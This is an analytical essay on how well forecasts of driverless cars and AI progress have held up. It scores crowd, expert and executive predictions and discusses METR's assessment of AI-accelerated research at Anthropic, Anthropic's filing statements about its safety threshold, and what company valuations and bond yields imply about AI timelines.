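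In 2017 and 2018 the Wharton School ran a tournament of 17 questions about cars on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, with nearly 1,600 participants. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, 2018) traces each forecast from opening to close. When GM announced that it would test self-driving cars in New York City, the crowd gave a 70% chance that the tests would start by April 2018, counting tests with backup drivers. The forecast stayed there until the end of 2017, halved in early January as GM seemed busy in California, and reached zero by the deadline. The tests did not start in time, so the crowd's first forecast had a squared error of 0.49, compared with about 0.12 for its mid-January forecast.

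The crowd was also too confident about safety. In mid-January 2018, it gave a probability of up to 90% that California would receive fewer than ten reports of accidents involving self-driving cars in the first half of the year. The state received four in January and 26 over the six months.

The tournament's question about Waymo seems at first to show the opposite error. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 July 2018, will Waymo launch a driverless transportation service* (2017) asked about a service "open to the public". The forecast started at about 75%, fell to 15% and stayed there until the organisers resolved the question "yes" in March 2018. A forecast of 15% for something that happened scores 0.7225, the worst crowd score in this section.

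It isn't clear that the event happened, though. The original wording said that a service for Waymo's invited "early riders" would count. On 4 December 2017, when the forecast was already falling, the organisers announced that the current early-rider programme would not count. Three months later they resolved the question "yes" because of that programme. Waymo didn't let the general public hail cars without safety drivers until October 2020. If the question required that, the answer was "no", the crowd's 15% scores 0.0225, and its initial 75% scores 0.5625. Kapoor and colleagues count this as one of only two questions on which the crowd ended up on the wrong side. A forecaster who took "open to the public" in its usual sense would probably disagree.

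One clearer case of a crowd forecasting too late a date is Metaculus' *When will WeRide begin testing their autonomous and fully driverless taxis*. The median forecast for the start of the Chinese company's driverless tests in California was June 2025, and the lower quartile was July 2021. The tests began in April 2021. Only 13 people took part, so this is weak evidence about crowds in general.

*When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed* (Metaculus, 2020) also asked when each of the higher SAE levels would become commercially available. A September 2025 listing showed 15 April 2021 for Level 3, 20 October 2020 for Level 4 and August 2029 for Level 5. The first two are probably the dates on which those parts of the question resolved, because they fall soon after Honda first leased a Level 3 car in Japan in March 2021 and Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix. If so,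 they are outcomes rather than forecasts and can't be used to score the crowd's accuracy, but they show that Level 4 arrived before Level 3. A forecaster who expected the levels to arrive in order, and waited for Level 3 before taking Level 4 seriously, would have reacted too late.

### Scoring Rodney Brooks's 2018 table

Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018, when enthusiasm for driverless cars was near its height. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. Eleven of the predictions are about driverless vehicles, and seven of those have an outcome clear enough to score.

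| Event | No earlier than | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | None yet |
| A reserved lane where such cars drive faster and closer together | 2024 | None yet |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2021 | Waymo, October 2020, if Phoenix's suburbs count |
| Taxi services of that kind, covering more ground, in 10 major cities | 2025 | Five cities in 2025, more than ten in 2026 |
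| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | About 15 areas in November 2026 |
| A driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | Waymo, 2020 in Phoenix and 2024 for everyone in San Francisco |
| A major city bans human drivers from a large area | 2027 | None yet |

Brooks's accuracy depends on whether Waymo's cars count as driverless, which is disputed because they can ask people for help remotely. To score his predictions, we can treat "no earlier than" a given year as a 10% chance of the event happening before that year. If Waymo counts as driverless from 2020, Brooks has five right and two wrong, and his average Brier score is 0.24, about the same as if he had said 50% each time. If Waymo doesn't count, all seven are right and his score is 0.01, close to a perfect 0.

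His clearest mistake was about when passengers would be able to choose their pick-up point. He expected driverless taxis with fixed stops around 2021 at the earliest, and taxis that could stop wherever a passenger wanted at least eleven years after that. Both abilities arrived at the same time. Even if the second is dated from June 2024, when the San Francisco service opened to everyone, his forecast was more than seven years too late. He seems to have overestimated how hard it would be for a car that could already handle a city's streets to pull over at any kerb. Expanding to more cities took about as long as he expected.

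A "no earlier than" prediction is also easy to get right, because it fails only if the event happens too early. Brooks gets credit for the reserved freeway lane, but "no earlier than 2019" or "no earlier than 2090" would be equally correct so far, since nobody has opened one. Such a prediction gives a planner little idea of when to expect the event. To show that he knew the timing, Brooks would also have needed to name a year by which each event *would* happen. He did that for only one of the eleven, the ban on human drivers, which he expected by 2031 and now calls himself "overly optimistic" about. For a planner, his table is a set of lower limits, most of which held.

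### First services, large services and cars that go anywhere

The size and direction of these errors depend on which event a forecast is about. Executives were much better at predicting that some company would launch a driverless service than that their own company would. The industry's dates for the first working service weren't bad. GM promised a driverless taxi service for 2019, and Waymo's opened to the public in October 2020, so GM's promise was off by less than two years if read as a forecast for the whole industry. GM's own service didn't start until 2022, and Ford still hasn't launched one.

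The executives' dates for a large service were far too early. Krafcik's million trips a day, Lyft's majority of rides and Musk's million taxis were all due between 2020 and 2022, and none had happened by the end of 2026. Brooks was right about the number of cities. Building a fleet and satisfying regulators takes years even after the cars work, so a forecast of scale is only partly a forecast of ability.

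The promised dates for a car that can drive itself anywhere have passed, and those predictions miss by more each year that no such car arrives. Musk said in July 2020 that he was confident Tesla would complete the "basic functionality" of Level 5 that year. Six years later, the cars Tesla sells to the public still need a supervising driver, although its taxis no longer do in some places. The Metaculus crowd was right to give low odds in 2021, and its August 2029 date for Level 5 can't be graded yet.

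The executives' record may also look worse than it was, because failed promises are more memorable. People remember Ford's promise of a car without a steering wheel because Ford didn't deliver it. If a quarter of all dated promises in the industry came true, six chosen at random would include at least one success about 82% of the time (1 − 0.75⁶), but the table of carmakers and Lyft has none. Either the industry did worse than one in four, or commentators have kept retelling the most embarrassing cases. The second explanation must be at least part of the reason. Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, correctly said in January 2017 that nobody in the industry was close to Level 5, but his statement is rarely quoted beside Musk's. Waymo's promise to double its cities in 2026 will probably be forgotten too, because it came true.

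The Wharton tournament largely avoids this problem, because its organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. Kapoor and colleagues judged that the crowd started out optimistic on six of the eight questions about self-driving cars. Three of the eight turned out favourably for the technology, including a settled lawsuit and the disputed question about Waymo. Eight questions from a single year are a small sample, but they are consistent with the famous failures and suggest that in 2017 even people with nothing to sell expected driverless cars to advance faster than they did.

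## Claims by executives and other insiders

Car companies' predicted dates for their own technology were mostly too early, even though the people who made the predictions knew more about it than anyone else. AI executives are in a similar position, so their claims are useful evidence for a forecaster, but the dates they give are likely to be too early as well.

### What insiders know

An AI company's staff work with its next model before the public sees it. They also know its scores on internal tests, how well small trial runs went, and how much computing equipment the company has ordered.

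Events in autumn 2026 give a rough idea of how useful this information is. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a chart of test scores for Anthropic's models. The scores of unreleased models ruled out the possibility that one strong model had been a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The released models alone had left that possibility open. Recent additions to the chart raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times the earlier pace to 1.9 times. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. His forecast was too cautious, whereas forecasts about driverless cars have usually been too optimistic.

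Spending plans also stay private until a company has to disclose them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's share-sale documents from early November showed $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing. The people who negotiated those contracts knew before anyone else roughly how much computing future models could use.

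Most of this knowledge is about the next year or two. Insiders haven't seen the models their companies will train in 2030, so an executive's advantage over a well-read outsider should shrink as the forecast date gets further away.

### Incentive, self-selection and planning optimism

The obvious reason to distrust executives is that they have an incentive to say an ability is close. Doing so can attract investors, customers and recruits, whom a more distant forecast could drive off.

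Self-selection would distort insiders' views even if they were all honest. Suppose 1,000 equally able researchers study the same evidence, and 100 of them conclude that general AI is five years away while the rest expect it to take decades. If only those 100 go to work for AI companies, every insider will sincerely say "five years". Their agreement comes from who applied for the jobs, so it adds nothing to the evidence all 1,000 had already seen. Selection also affects which predictions people hear about. The forum user jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on LessWrong, notes that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive near-term progress.

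Even people with nothing to sell often underestimate how long their projects will take. A 1994 study by the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross found that students finishing their theses expected to need 34 days on average and took 56. People who forecast their own projects tend to picture the steps of the plan and leave out the illnesses, broken equipment and failed experiments they can't foresee. An executive's date for a new ability is often the date in the plan, so it may be too early for the same reason.

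### Cheap talk and the puffery ruling

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it at the time. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. In their model, one person knows a fact and another has to make a decision that depends on it, but the first wants the second to decide as though the fact were slightly different.

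Suppose an ability will arrive within the next ten years, with every date equally likely, and only an executive knows when. An investor wants to guess the wait as accurately as possible. The executive wants the investor's guess to be one year too short.

The investor can't trust an exact date. If the investor took "six years" at face value, an executive who knew the wait was seven years would say six. The investor would learn to add a year, and the executive would respond by subtracting another. But a vaguer message can work. The executive says "soon" if the wait is less than seven years and "not soon" if it is more. An investor who hears "soon" guesses 3.5 years, the middle of that range, and one who hears "not soon" guesses 8.5. An executive who knows the wait is exactly seven years would like a guess of six, which is halfway between 3.5 and 8.5, so neither message is better. The executive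 prefers to say "soon" if the wait is shorter than that and "not soon" if it is longer, and so has no reason to lie.

The investor has learned something, but "soon" could mean anything from tomorrow to seven years away. A larger bias makes the message less useful. If the executive wanted the investor's guess to be at least 2.5 years too short, none of the executive's statements would carry any information, and the investor should ignore them.

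The model leaves out reputation. Real executives make many claims, and one known for accuracy risks that reputation by making an inaccurate claim. This deterrent only works if claims are definite enough to grade, and American law gives companies a reason to keep them vague. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by Tesla investors who accused Musk of misleading them about the company's self-driving technology. The judge ruled that statements by Musk were corporate "puffery", the legal term for optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Forecasters probably shouldn't rely on such statements either.

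### Spending, filings, resignations and warnings

A statement is more informative if someone who didn't believe it would stand to lose by making it. The potential loss makes the statement less likely when the claim is false, which raises its likelihood ratio. For example, if an insider would take a risky step with probability 60% when an ability is coming and 20% when it isn't, the step has a likelihood ratio of 3.

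Spending is the most visible costly signal. Rijo reports that in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion of short-term computing turned Anthropic's profit into an operating loss of $567 million. A company wouldn't spend that much if it expected demand for its models to collapse. But the spending doesn't show that its leaders expect general AI by any particular date, because ordinary sales growth could also justify it. Companies can also waste money on projects they sincerely believe in, as GM did when it funded Cruise for years before giving up. A high cost is evidence against lying, but it doesn't correct for self-selection or planning optimism.

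Securities filings carry legal risk because buyers can sue over a false statement of fact in a registration statement. The protection that Congress gave to forward-looking statements in 1995 doesn't cover initial public offerings. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the midpoint, so a serious misstatement could have been very expensive. But shareholders also sue over risks that a company left out, so companies list every risk they can think of. As a result, "we may" in a filing is very weak evidence, much weaker than "we have."

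People who resign can also give up a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed he would lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. It's hard to doubt that he meant what he said about AI. But he later moved his median date for an automated coder by more than a year within three months, so a forecaster who trusted his sincerity would still have had to choose between his dates.

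Warnings are harder to interpret because they may serve a company's interest even when they seem to go against it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies in an essay of 12 September 2026 to improve their models more slowly. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerously good, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The slowdown that Anthropic proposed in June also depended on its rivals agreeing, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that it won't slow down alone. A company that makes a conditional offer gives up little until someone accepts it, so these warnings are weaker evidence than a company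 delaying a model by itself would be.

### Why a repeated claim carries little news

Some executives say "next year" every year. Suppose one of them would say it with probability 0.95 if the ability really were a year away, and with probability 0.80 if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. A forecaster who starts at 20%, which is odds of 0.25, moves to odds of 0.297:

0.25 × 1.19 = 0.297, or about 23%

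The statement raises the probability by three percentage points. Five interviews in the same month don't add five times as much, because they all express one belief. Multiplying by 1.19 for each interview would wrongly give 37%.

A change in what the executive says is much more informative than a repeated claim. The same person would *fail* to say "next year" with probability 0.05 if the ability were a year away and 0.20 if it weren't. If they don't say it, the likelihood ratio of 0.25 cuts the forecast from 20% to about 6%. Listeners could learn very little from Musk's annual promises of full autonomy, but they should have paid attention if he had said one January that it would take five more years.

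### The delay ratio

A forecaster can also correct an executive's dates by measuring how late earlier ones were. The delay ratio is the time an event took divided by the time the executive predicted. If an executive predicts two years and the event takes three, the ratio is 1.5.

Many promises are still pending, and for these the ratio has only a lower bound. In December 2015 Musk said that Tesla would have complete autonomy in about two years. Eleven years later it doesn't, so the ratio is at least 11/2, or 5.5, and it grows by another half for every year that passes. Here are nine of the promises about driverless cars, with waits in years:

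| Promise | Stated wait | Wait so far | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson, 2015 | 4.5 | 5.5 (met) | 1.2 |
| Brin, 2012 | 5 | 8 (met) | 1.6 |
| Baidu, 2017 | 3 | 5 (met) | 1.7 |
| GM, 2017 | 2 | 5 (met) | 2.5 |
| Nissan, 2013 | 7 | 13 | over 1.9 |
| Ford, BMW and Lyft, 2016 (one each) | 5 | 10 | over 2.0 |
| Musk, 2015 | 2 | 11 | over 5.5 |

The four finished promises have a median ratio of about 1.65, but using that figure would be a mistake because the slowest promises are the most likely to be unfinished. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They often use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each case for as long as researchers observed it.

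Three of the nine promises came true by a ratio of 1.7, leaving 67% unmet. Nissan, Ford, BMW and Lyft drop out of the count around 2.0 because nobody knows yet what happens to them beyond that point, which leaves only GM and Musk. GM's service opened at 2.5, meeting one of the two remaining promises, so the estimated share still unmet halves from 67% to 33%. The median ratio is therefore 2.5, which turns an executive's "two years" into a median of five years.

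That number is fragile because the last step depends on GM alone, and because the method assumes that Ford and Lyft will eventually deliver at the same rate as the others, although both gave up on building the technology themselves. On the other hand, these promises are famous partly because they failed, which pushes the estimate up. The ratio can also exaggerate errors in short-range claims. For example, a six-month promise that comes true after 18 months has a ratio of 3 but is only a year late.

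### The record of AI company leaders

Only a few of AI leaders' predictions with deadlines can be graded so far. The table shows seven whose deadlines have passed, some of them from jessicata's lists.

| Speaker | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly met: agents came into use, but with little measurable effect on output |
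| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), January 2025 | He hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials | End of 2025 | Missed by Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he runs |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), April 2025 | In 12 to 18 months, AI will write "most of the code" for some of Meta's AI projects | October 2026 | Probably met |
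| Julian Schrittwieser (Anthropic researcher), 2025 | Models will "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Met, on software tasks |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI will be "capable of making very small discoveries" | 2026 | Met, and too modest |

Amodei's claim is the best known, and people still argue about what it meant. jessicata marked it "false in the relevant sense" and refused to count lines of code, since a simple script can produce any number of them. One commenter replied that lines are a natural measure of the amount of code, and thought Amodei probably meant economically useful code. Another linked to an evaluation that found AI hadn't written 90% of the lines even at Anthropic. The forecast seems to have failed by its deadline on each of these readings, but the argument could have gone on indefinitely if the true figure had been closer to 90%.

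Another of Musk's predictions comes due at the end of December 2026. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year, and "if it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure". This prediction will almost certainly prove wrong. Human researchers regularly make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but as of October AI still couldn't do so by itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

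If Zuckerberg's claim counts as a success, three of the seven came true, which is far better than Musk's two out of 33 for cars. The claims that came true were modest and concerned work that a model does on a computer. Those that failed required AI to beat every human, take over nearly all of an activity, or get a drug into trials. Seven cases are too few to establish that this pattern holds generally, and the success rate depends heavily on which claims are chosen. In the AI Forecast Ledger's selection, only one in five came true.

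Amodei has done better at forecasting business. In December 2025 he said that Anthropic's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year. The following June, when Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year, Fortune (2026) called the interview "prophetic". But an executive should be good at forecasting sales, since he can see the orders and prices, so this success is little reason to trust his dates for new abilities.

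The largest claims are still unresolved. Anthropic expected "powerful AI" that would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields in late 2026 or early 2027. Altman thought AGI would probably come during the current US president's term, which ends in January 2029. In 2025 Hassabis estimated that AI was three to five years from being able to invent its own scientific hypotheses, as Einstein did with relativity.

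### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

Outsiders can sometimes check insiders' claims. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny, a small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, from mid-August to late October 2026, working roughly as many hours as 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the team didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

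METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Progress on that index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

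The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Only the first would weaken the headline figure, and the public data don't show which is right.

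METR guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but other factors probably played a part in late 2025.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said that publishing this material could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but removing it also leaves the company in control of what the public sees. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Because most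 of that evidence is missing, the weight of the assessment depends on how far readers trust METR.

One reason for caution is that a member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. Another is that METR could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions, as it concedes. But METR (2026) had already publicly criticised Anthropic in May, when it judged that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR also took no payment for the new assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

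Part of METR's criticism in May was that a survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence, which METR thought was because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Those doubts are relevant to a more dramatic figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which reports that Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up from AI at about 12 times. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the project.

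She argues that the staff estimate of 12 fits METR's estimate. Progress comes from more computing as well as better algorithms, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. The steps are reasonable, but each has a wide range, and together they would have fitted a staff estimate of 5 or 15 almost as well, so the match with 12 is only weak support for it.

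### Anthropic's filing on its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration. To meet it, the company must "observe or expect" two years' worth of earlier progress in a single year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic described its position in three versions of its share-sale filing, and its statements about the threshold carried legal risk. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions.

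On 26 October 2026 Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said that it had "met this threshold based on what we expect from future models", and that the decision didn't rest on what it had observed from current ones.

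The change from "may" to "have" makes this a stronger signal than most executive statements. But Anthropic's incentives were mixed. Mowshowitz reads the original filing as a business plan built on AI that improves AI. If that reading is right, evidence of acceleration would please some investors. The same evidence also creates extra safety work for the company under its own policy and attracts regulators' attention.

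Anthropic's earlier statements leaned towards caution. Its public risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of the private figures, which is less than 2 but higher than most readers of the public report would have imagined. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

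The right correction for an insider's claim depends on who is making it, who the audience is, and what happens if the audience believes it. Musk had reasons to exaggerate how close his cars were to driving themselves, while a company reporting whether its model has reached a safety threshold the company set may have reasons to understate the model's capabilities. A forecaster therefore can't correct every claim by assuming a later date or a smaller capability.

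Nobody outside Anthropic will be able to grade the November determination as a forecast, because the company didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or by when.

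## Market prices

Market prices are attractive evidence for a forecaster because investors risk money on their judgments. Those who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 had read the same filing as everyone else, but they also had to value the company, and they would lose money if they overestimated its prospects. But share prices also depend on profit margins, bond yields depend on government borrowing, and the price of an event contract (a traded contract that pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens) depends on how its rules are worded. To estimate the probability of a capability from any of these, a forecaster has to make assumptions about everything else that moves the price.

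### Company valuations

Suppose a company will be worth a lot if one technology works and nothing if it doesn't. Its value today is roughly

value = p × market × share × margin × multiple ÷ (1 + d)^t

Here p is the chance of success, and the market is what customers would spend each year on the product if it succeeds. The share is the fraction of that spending that goes to the company, and the margin is the fraction of that revenue it keeps as profit. The multiple is how many years of profit a buyer would pay for the business, d is the yearly return investors demand, and t is the number of years they wait.

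In October 2024 investors valued Waymo at a little over $45 billion. Here are two invented sets of beliefs that lead to that price:

| | Doubtful investor | Confident investor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 30% | 75% |
| Yearly market in ten years | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Waymo's share | 20% | 10% |
| Profit margin | 20% | 16% |
| Yearly profit | $20 billion | $8 billion |
| Value in ten years, at 20 times profit | $400 billion | $160 billion |
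| Value today if it succeeds, at a 10% return | $154 billion | $62 billion |
| Value today | $46 billion | $46 billion |

The confident investor thinks success is two and a half times as likely as the doubtful investor does, but expects more competition and lower fares, so both would pay the same price. The required return matters just as much. If the doubtful investor demanded 15% a year instead of 10%, the same price would imply a 47% chance of success.

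Past valuations of driverless-car companies were not much of a guide to which of them would succeed.

| Company | Valuation | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $175 billion (Morgan Stanley's analysts, 2018); about $30 billion (investors, 2020) | Investors valued it at $126 billion in February 2026 |
| Cruise | $30 billion (January 2021) | GM stopped funding its taxis in December 2024, after spending over $10 billion |
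| Argo AI | $12.4 billion (July 2021) | Closed in October 2022; Ford wrote off $2.7 billion |
| Mobileye | $15.3 billion (Intel's purchase, 2017); about $17 billion (share offering, 2022) | Shares traded at about half the offer price at the end of 2025 |

In early 2021 investors valued Waymo and Cruise nearly equally, but only Waymo still runs taxis. Someone who had bought equal stakes in both would have had roughly one and a half times their money by February 2026, after accounting for the new shares Waymo issued. An ordinary US index fund returned more. So investors were slightly too optimistic about the pair and barely distinguished between them.

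Much of a self-driving company's valuation can have nothing to do with whether its cars can drive themselves. About half of Morgan Stanley's $175 billion valuation of Waymo came from moving freight, a business that Waymo shelved in 2023. The analysts cut their estimate to $105 billion in 2019, even though Waymo's cars were getting better, because the business was developing more slowly than they had expected. Mobileye's share price is even harder to interpret, because the company mostly sells cameras and chips that assist a human driver, and it could halve without anyone changing their mind about Level 4.

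### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the range it had proposed a week earlier (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts the resulting valuation at $1.5 trillion, up from the $965 billion at which private investors had valued the company in May. The banks running the sale used their full option to buy more shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026).

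The buyers could have justified the price by expecting only better versions of today's products, without expecting general AI. Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate, over 12 times as much as a year earlier. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year for five years needs the company to be worth $2.4 trillion in 2031. At 25 times profit and a 30% profit margin, that would take about $320 billion of yearly revenue. Sales would have to grow by 36% a year, much more slowly than they grew over the past year.

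A different buyer could value the ordinary business at only $530 billion and still pay the same price, because they see a 5% chance that the company builds something worth $20 trillion. The offer price is consistent with both buyers' beliefs, even though they disagree about what AI will be able to do in 2031.

The price also may not have been anybody's careful estimate. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the valuation discussed before the sale fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion and then to about $1 trillion, before the company filed a range of $1.26 to $1.4 trillion. What was known about the technology did not change by half over that period. Some buyers also had a reason to keep Anthropic well funded even if they thought its shares were a little expensive, because they make money when it buys computing. *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina,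 2026) reports that the investors who committed in advance included Google, Nvidia and TSMC, and Parekh puts the chip supply chain's purchases at $26 billion.

### Interest rates and explosive growth

Government bonds avoid some of these problems because their payments don't depend on any company's market share or margin. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term interest rates are the best price for forecasting AI. Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise in both of the extreme outcomes it considers, which are AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year and AI that causes human extinction. Share prices could rise or fall in these cases, because extinction would make shares worthless and fast growth raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits.

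The argument starts from a standard equation:

r = ρ + γg

In the equation r = ρ + γg, r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, and ρ is people's impatience, including their chance of dying before they can spend their savings. γ measures how much people want to spread their spending evenly over time. People have little reason to save if they expect to be rich next year, and no reason if they expect to die before then. When fewer people save, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

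Because it is uncertain whether such AI will arrive, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put yearly probabilities into a fuller version of the equation in an earlier forum post. They found that a 50% chance within five years should have raised the 30-year real rate by 13 percentage points, and a 50% chance within ten years by 6.5 points. The extra interest is nearly the same as the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives, which is about 13% in the first case and 7% in the second. Lenders want compensation for that risk every year because once transformative AI arrives, they will be either dead or so rich that repayment hardly matters.

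The same rule of thumb can be used in reverse to estimate a probability from a change in interest rates. The US 30-year real rate rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to around 3% in August 2026, according to Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. If expectations about AI caused the whole rise of 1.4 points, investors added about 1.4 percentage points to the yearly chance they gave to AI making the economy grow by 30%, or 13% over ten years. The Metaculus median of April 2030 for general AI implies a chance of nearly 20% a year. Both estimates could be right, because a system could pass the four Metaculus tests without making the economy grow by 30%.

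Even the 13% depends on an arbitrary starting point. The rate was −0.4% at the beginning of 2022, and measuring from there would give a rise of 3.4 points and a ten-year probability of 29%. Chow and colleagues attribute the jump during 2022 mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks' response.

The later rise also has several explanations. Robertson lists heavy government borrowing, expected increases in central bank rates, and a flood of bonds from technology companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. This last cause complicates the argument, since AI would be raising interest rates only because data centres are expensive, and the lenders may expect nothing unusual from the economy.

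Two reports from autumn 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether falls in AI shares lower bond yields. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields fell in October as investors sold AI shares and bought Treasury bonds for safety. But in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), the economist Robin Brooks (not the roboticist who made the driverless-car predictions) found that another fall in AI shares in early November had almost no effect on long-term yields. Brooks concludes that government deficits explain the high yields better than AI does. Neither episode lasted long enough to settle the question.

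Halperin uses interest rates only as a rough check. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, he put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years but still historically ordinary. He thinks this rules out strong confidence among investors that growth will soon reach 30%, or even 10%. He also thinks it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth, which would be very high by recent standards. Many AI abilities that a planner might care about would lead to growth below 5%.

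### Whether investors would act on a belief about AI

Chow and colleagues argue that bond prices can reflect expectations about transformative AI even if most bond traders have never thought about it. If real interest rates should have been three percentage points higher, long-term US government bonds alone were overpriced by about $1 trillion, and a few well-funded traders who noticed would have had a strong incentive to sell until the price was right.

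That reply is unconvincing because the bet is expensive to hold. Someone who bets against a bond has to pay its interest and put up collateral, possibly for years, and may have to close the position at a loss if rates fall first. If AI then causes extinction, nobody can collect, and if it causes abundance, the winnings are worth much less to the winner. So the bet pays well only if other investors change their minds before the AI arrives. Chow and colleagues accept this for extinction, but they find it implausible that other investors would fail to see it coming until the very end.

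They also point out that someone who expects money to matter less soon can benefit without winning a bet, by borrowing now and spending the money. Some evidence suggests that individuals act on this kind of expectation. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But leaving college is an easier decision than taking out a large 30-year loan, and few people can borrow at the rate a government pays.

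Nobody knows γ very well either. If investors became sure that growth would rise from 2% to 5%, the equation implies that the interest rate would rise by 1.5 percentage points with γ at 0.5, and by 6 points with γ at 2. Uncertainty about γ matters less for the most extreme outcomes, where the repayment is nearly worthless to the lender anyway.

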